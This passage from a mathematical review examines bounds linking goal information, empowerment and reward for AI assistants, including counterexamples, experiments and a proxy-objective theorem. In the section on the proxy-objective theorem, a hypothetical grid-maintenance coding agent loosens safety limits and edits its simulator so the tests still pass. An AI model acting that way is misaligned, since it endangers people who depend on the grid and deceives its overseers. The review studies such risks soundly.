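The lemma also applies the entropy bound to the whole window as if it were a single Boltzmann choice, but the person makes one such choice per action. The probability of the whole run is the product of the probabilities of these choices, so their values add up in the exponent. If a fresh drink is at stake each time, two reaches at $\beta=1$ carry 0.199 nats about her goal, more than the 0.135 that Lemma B.2 would allow for one choice. The two drinks together are worth up to 2, so this example breaks the paper's limit of 1 on total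 value. Perhaps a careful argument could use that limit to bound the sum over the window, but the paper does not give one.

The most serious error concerns the value itself. Lemma B.2 depends on the *range* of the values, since a Boltzmann-rational person responds only to differences between her options. Lemma B.3 replaces that range with the average gain over random choice, which is smaller, and then with the average value. In the tea and coffee example the range is 1, and a single action is enough to test the lemma:

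| β | Goal information (nats) | (β/e)², using the range | (β/e)², times squared gain | (β/e)², times squared average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.0005 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.541 | 0.079 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 0.603 | 2.165 | 0.503 | 2.088 |

At $\beta=1$ the person takes the right tin 73.1% of the time, so her average value is 0.731 and the lemma's ceiling is $(0.731/e)^2=0.072$ nats, but her reach carries 0.111 nats. The lemma fails in this example whenever $\beta$ is below about 1.6, and the intermediate inequality, which uses the gain, fails in all four rows. The violation is larger with more options. With ten equally likely drinks and ten tins at $\beta=1$, one reach carries 0.073 nats, but the ceiling is 0.007.

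These figures were calculated for this report, not taken from a published critique, and readers can check them with the Boltzmann formula. They disprove the lemma as a statement about arbitrary values between 0 and 1. They do not by themselves disprove Theorem 3.1, because the tea-or-coffee example lacks the theorem's reward prior and long horizon, and a theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong.

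### The step from an infinite sum to one window

Effective empowerment is a sum over infinitely many actions. The first line of the proof replaces it with the information in a single window of $K+1$ actions, citing the chain rule, but the chain rule covers only the actions in the window. If every action carried 0.01 nats of information about the future, with no overlap, and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted sum would be 1 nat, while a window of ten actions would contain 0.1. Each term of the sum is also conditioned on the states up to that action, whereas the window formula leaves out the states between actions, and the waiter example showed how much this can matter.

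Lemma B.3 also fails for long windows. Under skill coverage there are infinitely many possible reward functions, and for a fixed $\gamma$ a longer record of choices can identify the true one ever more precisely, so goal information grows without limit as the window lengthens. But the lemma's upper bound never exceeds $(\beta/e)^2$, however long the window.

### The theorem in a world with two rooms

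We can test the theorem in a very small world. At every step, a person chooses which of two rooms to be in next, and the robot does nothing. She can always go back, so her choices have no lasting effect on the world, as the proof requires. Skill coverage means that one room gets a share $u$ of the total reward and the other gets $1-u$, where $u$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

In this world, a wrong choice puts the human in the worse room for only one step, and that step's share of her total reward shrinks toward zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=1$, even someone who cares about only one of the rooms chooses it just 50.2% of the time. Her effective empowerment is about 0.0049 nats, and its square root is 0.070.

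The theorem's verdict depends on how one reads the reward prior, because the paper describes it inconsistently. It says that rewards average zero and also that $J$ lies between 0 and 1. The printed formula fits neither description. It subtracts a constant outside the scaling by $1-\gamma$, so with two states and $\gamma=0.99$ every person's total reward would be −49 or less. This looks like a misplaced bracket, and there are two natural corrections:

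| Reading of the prior | J | (β/e) J | Square root of effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards are never negative | 0.501 | 0.184 | 0.070 |
| Rewards average zero | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.070 |

If rewards average zero, the theorem is false in this world, and its two sides differ by a factor of about 230. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 widens the gap, to a factor of about 730 at $\gamma=0.999$. The proof compares the two sides only in the limit, where both are zero, so it doesn't establish which side is larger for any $\gamma$ below 1.

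If rewards are never negative, the inequality holds, but for a trivial reason. A person who moved between the rooms blindly would already have a $J$ of 0.5. So would a person whom the robot had locked in one room, with no empowerment at all. In any finite world where the person can always get from every state to every other, her choices become nearly random as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Effective empowerment then shrinks to zero while $J$ settles at one divided by the number of states, whether the robot helps her or not. (The paper calls $J$ a "soft" value, a term that usually implies a bonus for random behaviour, but its formula includes no such bonus.)

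### What a repaired argument could support

A correct inequality does connect goal information with reward. The derivation of the $\beta^2\Delta^2/8$ bound wrote the divergence of a Boltzmann choice from a uniform one as $\beta$ times the average value of her choices, minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{\beta Q}$ over all options. That logarithm is at least $\beta$ times the average value of a random option. For a single action, therefore,

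$$I(R;A_t\mid h)\;\le\;\beta\;\mathbb E\big[Q(A_t)-Q(\hat A_t)\big]$$

In words, the person's average gain over random choice is at least the goal information in nats divided by $\beta$. For tea and coffee at $\beta=1$, the gain is 0.231 and the information is 0.111 nats. The paper's intended result was also a lower bound on something like reward, but this bound is linear and applies to a gain.

The difference between a gain and a reward matters if the assistant can change what a random choice would be worth. Suppose the drink the person wants is worth 1 to her, and sugar makes the other drink worth 0.9. At $\beta=1$, her reach carries 0.001 nats about her goal and her expected reward is 0.95. If an assistant takes away the sugar, so that the wrong drink is worth 0, the goal information rises to 0.111 nats and her gain over random choice also rises, but her expected reward falls to 0.73.

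A reward prior that averages zero and treats all states alike would prevent this. Behaviour that ignores the goal then has an expected reward of zero, whatever the robot does, and for a single permanent choice the gain over random choice is $J$. The repaired argument would show that $J$ is at least the goal information divided by $\beta$. But Lemma B.1 fails for permanent choices, so effective empowerment can be far above goal information. The lemma holds in worlds where choices have no lasting effect, but there almost no reward depends on each choice. The argument therefore supports a link between goal information and reward, but the step from empowerment to goal information is still missing. An assistant could instead maximise goal revelation, which for a single action never exceeds the goal information. It would then need a list of goals and a model of how the person pursues them, which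 the paper set out to avoid.

The drinks machine with crossed wires is not a counterexample, because a person who is Boltzmann-rational given how the machine behaves would usually press the other button.

Even the repaired version depends heavily on the reward prior. Under skill coverage, a person is as likely to care about the position of a light switch as to want to enter a room. The paper acknowledges that other priors would need a correction term in favour of the states people are more likely to want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that their example of a board of useless switches applies to this whole line of work. Their perfectly rational person ignores the switches, so she has no *effective* empowerment over them. With every door shut, a Boltzmann-rational person would be indifferent between all twelve of her actions and would flip a switch seven times in twelve. Her choices would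 then have 2.62 bits of influence on the next state at every step, none of it related to the room she wants.

### Results in Overcooked

The experiments in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* do not depend on the theorem. They use $\gamma=0.9$, which is far from the limit in the proof. The simulated cook was trained to copy recorded human play, so the experiments do not need the assumption that it is Boltzmann-rational. The paper's method, ESR, learns to estimate how much the cook's current action changes the likely future and rewards the assistant for making that change large.

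The main test was Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare dishes together. The researchers compared ESR with AvE, the earlier method of Du and colleagues, with an assistant that infers the reward, and with one that acts at random. The average scores in three kitchens were:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
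| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant. In the Coordination Ring, it learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. The reward inference baseline did no better than the random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so the experiment can't show how ESR would compare with reward inference that worked.

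In a simpler test, a simulated person walked to a goal on a grid while the assistant moved blocks out of the way. With two blocks, ESR eventually matched AvE but learned more slowly. With five or more, ESR did much better than AvE, which fell below the random assistant. A greedy version of ESR that considered only the current step's influence did far worse than the version that also planned for later influence. None of these experiments involved real people.

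The paper also describes a risk that no proof of this kind would remove. People often want things that reduce their options. For example, having a child limits where a couple can travel on holiday, so an assistant that maximised the couple's influence over the future might work against their having one.

### Later work on empowering assistants

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. It trains them on 4,138 examples drawn from programming-contest submissions. It sets $\gamma=0$, the opposite extreme from the long horizon in Theorem 3.1, so only the immediate effect of the person's next action counts. The method replaces the mutual information with a convenient upper bound, an entropy, which also counts unpredictable behaviour unrelated to influence. In a test with language models acting as the programmers, the trained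 assistants beat every baseline on the share of problems solved at the first attempt. In a study with 18 people, participants generally preferred the assistant trained for empowerment.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use effective empowerment to measure how capable an AI agent is without setting it particular tasks. They describe the 2024 theorem as proving that empowerment bounds average reward from below when rewards are uniform across states. This inspired their hypothesis that agents with more empowerment also earn more reward, which they test in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and in web-browsing and tool-use tasks. They report a strong correlation, and this evidence does not depend on the theorem. Their estimator subtracts one InfoNCE lower bound from another, so the result is not guaranteed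 to be either an upper or a lower bound. In the two games, however, it tracked directly calculated values well, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

In all these studies, an assistant helps one person at a time or an agent works alone. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander whom the assistant is not trying to help. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. The paper defines *bystander disempowerment* as how much lower the bystander's effective empowerment is than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

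They prove that this drop must occur if the trained assistant takes actions that help the user but harm the bystander so often that the bystander's losses outweigh any gains elsewhere. To measure how common the drop is, they generated grid worlds in which a user and a bystander each walk to goals while the assistant moves boxes. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues quote 27% to 56%, apparently from another version of the paper.) The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. The bystanders followed fixed policies, whereas real people might adapt or complain.

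Bystander disempowerment is a drop in mutual information, so it measures harm imperfectly. A bystander counts as disempowered even if she loses influence only over things she doesn't care about, but not if she keeps her influence and can no longer reach her goal.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that empowerment as a channel capacity ignores people's limited rationality, whether they attain their goals, and how to weigh several people against each other. It proposes to measure power by what a person could attain. For each goal $g$ on a list, $C_g$ is the discounted probability that she would achieve it if she pursued it, and her *individual power* is

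$$\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}\qquad\text{with }\zeta>1$$

The exponent gives more weight to goals a person can reliably achieve. With $\zeta=2$, a person who is certain to achieve one goal scores 0, while a person with a 50% chance of achieving each of two goals scores −1. A person who can enter any of four rooms scores 2. If the robot shuts all the doors, her score falls to minus infinity, even if she can still flip many switches.

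The drawback is that the robot must again have a list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one. This is easier than reward inference because the robot doesn't have to work out which goal the person has, but errors in the model carry over into the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising individual power could exploit the choice of which goals are on the list.

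## What a number of bits implies for an assistant

A designer who knows that each action carries at most 0.18 bits still has to work out how often an assistant will misjudge what a person wants, and how much it gains by watching her. *Fano's inequality* helps with the first question by giving a lower bound on the error rate of any observer with a given amount of information.

### Fano's inequality

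Suppose an observer watches the person's actions and then names one of $N$ goals, and let $P_e$ be the probability that the guess is wrong. Now imagine a friend who knows the goal and corrects the observer. He begins by revealing whether the guess was right, which takes at most $h(P_e)$ bits, the entropy of that yes-or-no answer. If the guess was wrong, he also names the true goal from the other $N-1$, which takes at most $\log_2(N-1)$ more. After that no uncertainty is left, so the uncertainty before the friend spoke can't have been larger than his corrections:

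$$H(R\mid A)\le h(P_e)+P_e\log_2(N-1)$$

If the goals are equally likely, the left-hand side is $\log_2 N-I(R;A)$. A simpler and slightly weaker version follows because $h(P_e)$ is at most 1 and $\log_2(N-1)$ is less than $\log_2 N$:

$$P_e\ge 1-\frac{I(R;A)+1}{\log_2 N}$$

With 16 equally likely goals and one bit revealed, this gives $1-2/4$, so any observer is wrong at least half the time. The exact version raises that minimum to 51.2%. An observer who hadn't watched would be wrong 93.75% of the time.

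Some behaviour lets an observer reach the lowest error rate possible for a given number of bits. If the person chooses among 16 tins at $\beta=2.66$ and only the matching tin has any value, her reach carries 1 bit about her goal. She takes the right tin 48.8% of the time, so the observer's best guess, the tin she takes, is wrong 51.2% of the time. Other behaviour that carries 1 bit leaves the observer wrong much more often. If her action shows only which half of the list her goal is in, eight candidates remain and the observer is wrong 87.5% of the time.

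The simpler version is useless for short lists. For tea or coffee at $\beta=1$, it gives a negative error rate, while the exact version gives the true value, 26.9%.

Fano's inequality and an upper bound on goal information together limit how quickly an assistant can become reliable. For example, if a noisily rational person with $\beta\Delta=1$ wants one of 1,024 equally likely folders, each action carries at most 0.180 bits about which one. To be wrong no more than half the time, the assistant needs at least 4.0 bits, which takes at least 23 actions. To be wrong no more than 10% of the time, it needs at least 8.53 bits, or 48 actions. Certainty takes at least 56 actions, so tolerating a 10% error rate lowers the minimum by only eight actions.

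An assistant can do better by offering several suggestions. If it shows a list of three, a correct list still leaves up to $\log_2 3$ bits of uncertainty, and the same argument gives

$$H(R\mid A)\le h(P_e)+(1-P_e)\log_2 3+P_e\log_2(N-3)$$

where $P_e$ is now the probability that her goal isn't on the list. With 16 goals and one bit, the list misses her goal at least 27% of the time.

A wrong guess about the goal may not matter if the assistant would have helped in the same way. Suppose the 16 goals fall into four equal groups, and every goal in a group calls for the same help. By the data-processing inequality, actions that carry one bit of information about the goal carry at most one bit about the group. Fano's inequality then gives a minimum error rate of 18.9% for guessing the group, compared with 51.2% for guessing the goal. A designer should therefore apply Fano's inequality to the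 choice the assistant has to make, which may be much simpler than the person's goal.

### How much watching can help

Error rates treat every mistake as equally bad. More generally, let $g(x,r)$ be the payoff, between 0 and 1, when the assistant gives help $x$ to a person with goal $r$. An assistant that hasn't watched gives the help with the highest expected payoff under its prior. If it has watched, it can choose the best help for its new belief. The difference in average payoff between the two is at most

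$$\sqrt{\frac{I(R;A)}{2}}$$

with the information in nats.

To see why, suppose that the assistant has seen action $a$ and chosen help $x$. Before it saw $a$, it expected $x$ to earn no more than the best help under the prior. The improvement is therefore at most the change in the expected payoff of $x$ as the belief moves from $P(r)$ to $P(r\mid a)$. For payoffs between 0 and 1, this change can't exceed the *total variation distance*, the largest change in the probability of any set of goals. *Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result, limits that distance in turn:

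$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\mid a),P(\cdot)\big)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,P(\cdot)\big)}$$

The last step is to average over the actions. The average KL divergence of the new belief from the old one is the goal information, and the average of a square root is never larger than the square root of the average.

In the tea and coffee example, let the payoff be 1 if the assistant fetches the right drink and 0 otherwise:

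| β | Ceiling on the gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.123 | 0.122 |
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.482 |

At $\beta=1$, the assistant fetches the right drink 73.1% of the time after watching one reach, up from 50%.

For a noisily rational person, substituting the bound $\beta^2\Delta^2/8$ for the goal information gives a simpler ceiling. One action can raise the assistant's expected payoff by at most $\beta\Delta/4$, and $n$ actions by at most $\beta\Delta\sqrt n/4$. If the person prefers one of two brands of tea by only 0.1 and $\beta=1$, one choice raises the chance of guessing her favourite by at most 0.025, which is almost exactly the true gain. (If the payoffs span a range other than 1, the ceiling is multiplied by that range. Choosing the right brand is worth only 0.1 to her, so the assistant's gain in her terms is at most 0.0025.)

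Because of the square root, even a little information can allow a relatively large gain, so 0.01 nats allows a gain of up to 0.07. The ceiling reaches 1 at 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, and above that it no longer limits the gain. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality instead gives $\sqrt{1-e^{-I}}$, which always stays below 1 but is looser when there is little information.

Information can also be useless to the assistant. The colleague who puts the probability of tea at 0.9 gets 0.041 nats from one reach at $\beta=1$, which bounds his gain at 0.143. But even if he sees her reach for the coffee tin, his probability for tea falls only to 0.768. He therefore fetches tea whichever tin she reaches for, and his actual gain is zero.

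### What an average hides

An observer thinks a user is equally likely to want any of the 65,536 folders on a computer. One user types the full name of the folder she wants one time in sixteen, and otherwise opens the file browser, which reveals nothing. A typed name gives 16 bits, so her action carries 1 bit on average. Another user always starts by opening one of two drives, each of which holds half the folders, so his action also carries 1 bit.

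| | Types the name one time in sixteen | Always opens the right drive |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of guessing the folder | about 1 in 16 | 1 in 32,768 |
| Chance of guessing the drive | 0.531 | 1 |

An assistant that has to open the right folder after seeing one action is about 2,000 times as likely to succeed with the first user as with the second. Fano's inequality gives the same bound for both users, a success rate of at most 9%, because both behaviours carry 1 bit. If the assistant only has to connect the right drive, though, the second user is much easier to help.

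*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) recounts Geoffrey Smith's objection to measuring information leaks in computer systems by mutual information. An average number of bits suits sending messages over many uses of a channel, but an attacker may see only one output, or a few, before guessing the secret. An assistant that has to act after seeing one or two of a human's actions is in a similar position.

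Smith's alternative is *min-entropy leakage*, which compares the best chance of guessing the secret before and after the observation. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) calls these chances the prior and posterior *vulnerability*. For a goal and a person's actions, they are

$$V(R)=\max_r P(r),\qquad V(R\mid A)=\sum_a\max_r P(r,a)$$

and the leakage is $\log_2\frac{V(R\mid A)}{V(R)}$. The user who sometimes types the name raises the chance of a correct guess by a factor of about 4,097, a leakage of 12 bits. The user who opens a drive doubles it, a leakage of 1 bit.

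Min-entropy leakage can also be lower than mutual information. It is 0 bits for the colleague who would fetch tea whatever she does, although her reach carries 0.059 bits. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) studies *maximal leakage*, which allows for an observer who wants to guess anything that depends on the secret. For a choice between two tins with error rate $p$, it is $\log_2(2(1-p))$, or 0.548 bits at $\beta=1$. The paper proves that small maximal leakage is a stricter requirement than small mutual information, so an action can make a correct guess much more likely even under a low limit on mutual information.

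A noisily rational person with a small $\beta\Delta$ can't behave like the user who occasionally types the whole name. Whatever her goal, each of her actions is at most $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as likely as it would be under uniform choice. Summing the best guesses over all her actions shows that seeing one action can multiply the chance of guessing her goal correctly by at most $e^{\beta\Delta}$. At $\beta\Delta=1$ this factor is 2.72, however many folders there are. The user who types the name must either have a much larger $\beta\Delta$ at those moments or not be Boltzmann-rational.

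*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* also describes *g-leakage*, which scores a guess with any payoff between 0 and 1 instead of only as right or wrong. The attacker's highest expected payoff is then the same quantity as the assistant's, so the $\sqrt{I/2}$ ceiling limits how much an observation can raise it. The ceiling is 0.589 for both computer users, but the actual gain is 0.5 for the assistant that connects the right drive for the second user and 0.0625 for the one that opens the first user's folder.

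### From success to information

Fano's inequality also gives the minimum information needed for a given success rate. If people usually get what they want, and different people want different things, then the results must reveal something about what they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this to derive lower bounds on goal revelation, the information about the goal in the sequence of world states.

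Their *Fano floor* uses a simple observer, who assumes that whatever the person got was what she wanted. If no sequence of states can satisfy two goals, this observer is right at least as often as the person succeeds. For $N$ equally likely goals and an average success rate $c$ of at least $1/N$, Fano's inequality then gives

$$I(R;\xi)\ge\log_2N-h(c)-(1-c)\log_2(N-1)$$

The drinks machine delivers the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down. With two drinks, the floor is $1-0.469=0.531$ bits, but the amount actually revealed is 0.9 bits. The floor is lower because it depends only on the success rate, so it has to hold even for the least informative kind of failure, in which the machine delivers the wrong drink. The floor is exact for a machine that fails that way.

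The paper states the floor in terms of individual power, so it replaces the success rate with the average of $C_g^{\,\zeta}$ over the goals, where $C_g$ is the chance of achieving goal $g$. This can't be higher than the average of $C_g$. With $\zeta=2$, the drinks machine's 0.9 becomes 0.81 and the floor falls to 0.299 bits. Higher individual power means a higher floor, unless the two values being compared are both so low that the floor is zero. When every goal is certain to be achieved, the floor equals the entropy of the goal.

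A robot that maximises individual power therefore maximises a lower bound on how much the human's actions reveal about their goal, but not necessarily the amount they reveal. The amount revealed does not give a lower bound on individual power in return, as the example of the machine with crossed wires showed.

Many goals are not mutually exclusive. For example, someone who visits the kitchen and then the garden also achieves the goal of visiting the kitchen. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can make such goals mutually exclusive by counting only the first target a person reaches, but then a successful trip that passes through another target counts as a failure, which reduces the lower bound on mutual information. Calculating the bound also requires the person's chance of success under goals she doesn't have, which no record of her behaviour can provide.

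Their *satisfaction floor* avoids both problems. It needs only the share of interactions that satisfy the goal the person was pursuing, $\bar P$, and the average number of goals on the list that an interaction satisfies, intended or not, $\bar K$:

$$I(R;\xi)\ge \bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}$$

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. To derive the bound, we pair each person's goal first with what happened to her, and then with what happened to somebody chosen at random. The goal is satisfied with probability $\bar P$ in the real pairs and $\bar K/N$ in the shuffled ones. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the distributions of real and shuffled pairs, and this divergence cannot increase when we record only whether the goal was satisfied in each pair.

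Suppose a café's ordering system serves customers with eight possible goals, some of which overlap, such as "something hot" and "something with milk". The logs show that 80% of customers get what they wanted, and that an average order satisfies 1.6 of the eight goals. Chance alone would satisfy a goal 20% of the time, so the floor is

$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.2}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.8}=1.2\text{ bits}$$

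out of a possible 3. Another café gives everyone the same hot, milky coffee, which happens to satisfy 80% of its customers. An average order now satisfies 6.4 of the eight goals, so chance would do just as well and the floor is zero. A manager who looked only at customer satisfaction could not tell the two cafés apart.

The floor doesn't by itself show that a system works well. For the working drinks machine it is 0.654 bits, which is higher than the Fano floor because the logs show that breakdowns satisfy nobody. After somebody crosses the wires, it rises to 0.862 bits, because a machine that never gives the right drink is even further from chance. Anyone who monitors a system with this floor must therefore also check that $\bar P$ is above $\bar K/N$.

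Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose the satisfaction floor for tracking how much control users keep as AI systems take over more of their affairs. Both statistics are averages, so their estimates improve with more data at the usual rate. But the logs must record each person's goal and whether she achieved it, and a wrong label makes the estimate wrong. The formula assumes every goal is equally common. If some are more common in the logs, an analyst can replace $\bar K/N$ with the success rate computed after shuffling the goals among the interactions, and the same proof applies. The paper recommends the floor only as a monitor, because a system rewarded for its score would learn to distort the measurement.

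### Helping people who are still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) applies Fano's inequality to a person who doesn't yet know what she likes. In a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model of learning by trial and error, a player repeatedly chooses among $N$ options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm and the robot decides which one to pull. She sees the resulting reward, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

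Suppose the robot pulls a worse arm than the best one with probability at most $f$ at a given time. Her suggestions up to then must carry at least

$$(1-f)\log_2N-1$$

bits about which arm is best. With 16 arms and an error rate of 25%, that is 2 bits. The same amount must also pass from the rewards she has seen to her suggestions, since she knows about the arms only through those rewards.

The proof assumes that every arm is equally likely to be the best, although the proposition doesn't state this. If the robot already knows that a particular one of the 16 arms is best 99% of the time, it can pull that arm and be wrong 1% of the time without any information from the person, yet the formula gives a minimum of 2.96 bits. The bound is also weak when there are few arms. With four arms, it never exceeds 1 bit, and it is zero or negative for error rates of 50% or more.

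The bound suggests that somebody who learns badly by herself could still be easy to help if her suggestions are informative. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen when each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. Consider a person who suggests the same arm again after a reward of 1 and switches to a random different arm after a reward of 0. Alone, she never stops returning to bad arms. But the robot can infer each reward exactly from her next suggestion, so it can follow the best possible learning strategy as if it had seen the rewards itself.

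The experiment used simulated people, four arms and 50 rounds. *Regret* is the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. With a trained robot's help, the person who stays or switches had a regret of 3.5, which was 3.75 lower than without help and close to the 3.2 of the best learner acting alone. Across a dozen or so ways of learning, the mutual information between the best arm and the person's first five suggestions had a correlation of −0.82 with the assisted pair's regret, so more informative people tended to be easier to help. Several of these ways of learning were the same two strategies with different amounts of randomness, so they are not fully independent evidence.

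The robot must also know how the person learns. When it treated the person who stays or switches as someone who already knew the best arm and occasionally made mistakes, she lost 1.97 more reward than she would have without any help. Her strategy works well partly because the robot can override her suggestions. In a version where her own choices took effect, she had to actually pull another arm to signal a bad reward, and the strategy lost much of its advantage.

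Even a person who communicates perfectly can only pass on what she has seen. If the robot settles on one arm too early, she never learns about the others, and her suggestions can't reveal which is best. The robot therefore has to let her see results from the different arms before it can learn from her which one to choose. In another version, where the robot decided each round whether to act or let the person act, it learned to try the arms on her behalf, then watch what she chose, and finally keep pulling the arm it thought best.

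### How many bits a reward function needs

In the bandit, the robot keeps receiving information while it acts. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead consider a designer who must specify an AI system's objective in advance. The designer's true reward function, $r^*$, is too complicated to write down, so the system maximises a *proxy*, $\hat r$, based on code, examples or people's choices. If the designer's message to the system has a fixed length of $k$ bits, the data-processing inequality limits $I(r^*;\hat r)$ to at most $k$ bits. So if the proxy must share a certain number of bits with $r^*$, the message must be at least that many bits long.

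A simplified version shows why this minimum can be large. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into a million groups, and only one group will be attainable. The system will discover which one, but the designer has to choose the proxy before then. So in as many groups as possible, the outcome with the highest proxy reward must be safe, and learning which outcomes are safe in one group reveals nothing about the others.

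If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, each group needs an average of 3.98 bits, the KL divergence between a 50% chance and a 0.1% chance. The proof uses the same comparison with shuffled pairs as the proof of the satisfaction floor. The million groups together need about 4 million bits. A choice between two outputs carries at most 1 bit, so the designer would need to collect about 4 million choices.

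The general theorem has the same two factors:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ge\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D\Big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}\big(\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\big)\Big)$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a yes-or-no distribution with probability $p$ of yes. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest average reward that the designer considers safe. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when a very capable system maximises the best objective that contains no information about $r^*$. A capable system has some chance of being able to bring about each outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these averages.

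One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could rule out this trick, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many others to list. In their model, the danger comes from the agent's competence. An agent that did nothing, or acted at random, would probably do little harm, because even getting a change accepted takes skill.

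They estimate that describing one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. This overstates what the theorem shows. The designer only has to provide enough information to find *some* safe outcome, not to describe a particular one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, that takes about 10 bits, however long the description of each outcome is. The divergence would reach terabytes only if the share of safe outcomes were smaller than one in $2^{\text{trillions}}$. In the example with a million groups, the total is half a megabyte, which is a small file but a lot of information to collect from people's choices.

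The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so nothing the designer says about one outcome applies to another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters with the same reward and $p_{\text{att}}$ refers to the easiest cluster to reach. They argue that clustering hardly lowers the minimum, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same circumstances. That is plausible for narrow clusters, but if "the grid runs much as it does today" is one broad cluster that a capable agent can almost always reach, $p_{\text{att}}$ is close to 1 and the minimum shrinks to a few bits.

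The result also depends on the system knowing its environment and maximising the proxy without restraint. Marklund and colleagues prove that any positive amount of information can be useful to a more limited system, provided that some of the equally good uninformed policies would turn out better than others. The limited system is penalised for moving away from those policies, and for some strength of the penalty it does better on average than they do. The proof doesn't give designers a way to find that strength.

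Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer provides information only once, before the system acts. The proxy therefore has to cover outcomes that will never be attainable, which is why the factor $1/p_{\text{att}}$ appears. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system could instead keep learning what people want while it acts, but leave the analysis to future work. In the example with a million groups, an assistant that first discovered which group was attainable would need only 3.98 bits about that group. Learning them from a noisily rational person with $\beta\Delta=1$ would take at least 23 actions, compared with 22 million to cover every group in advance.
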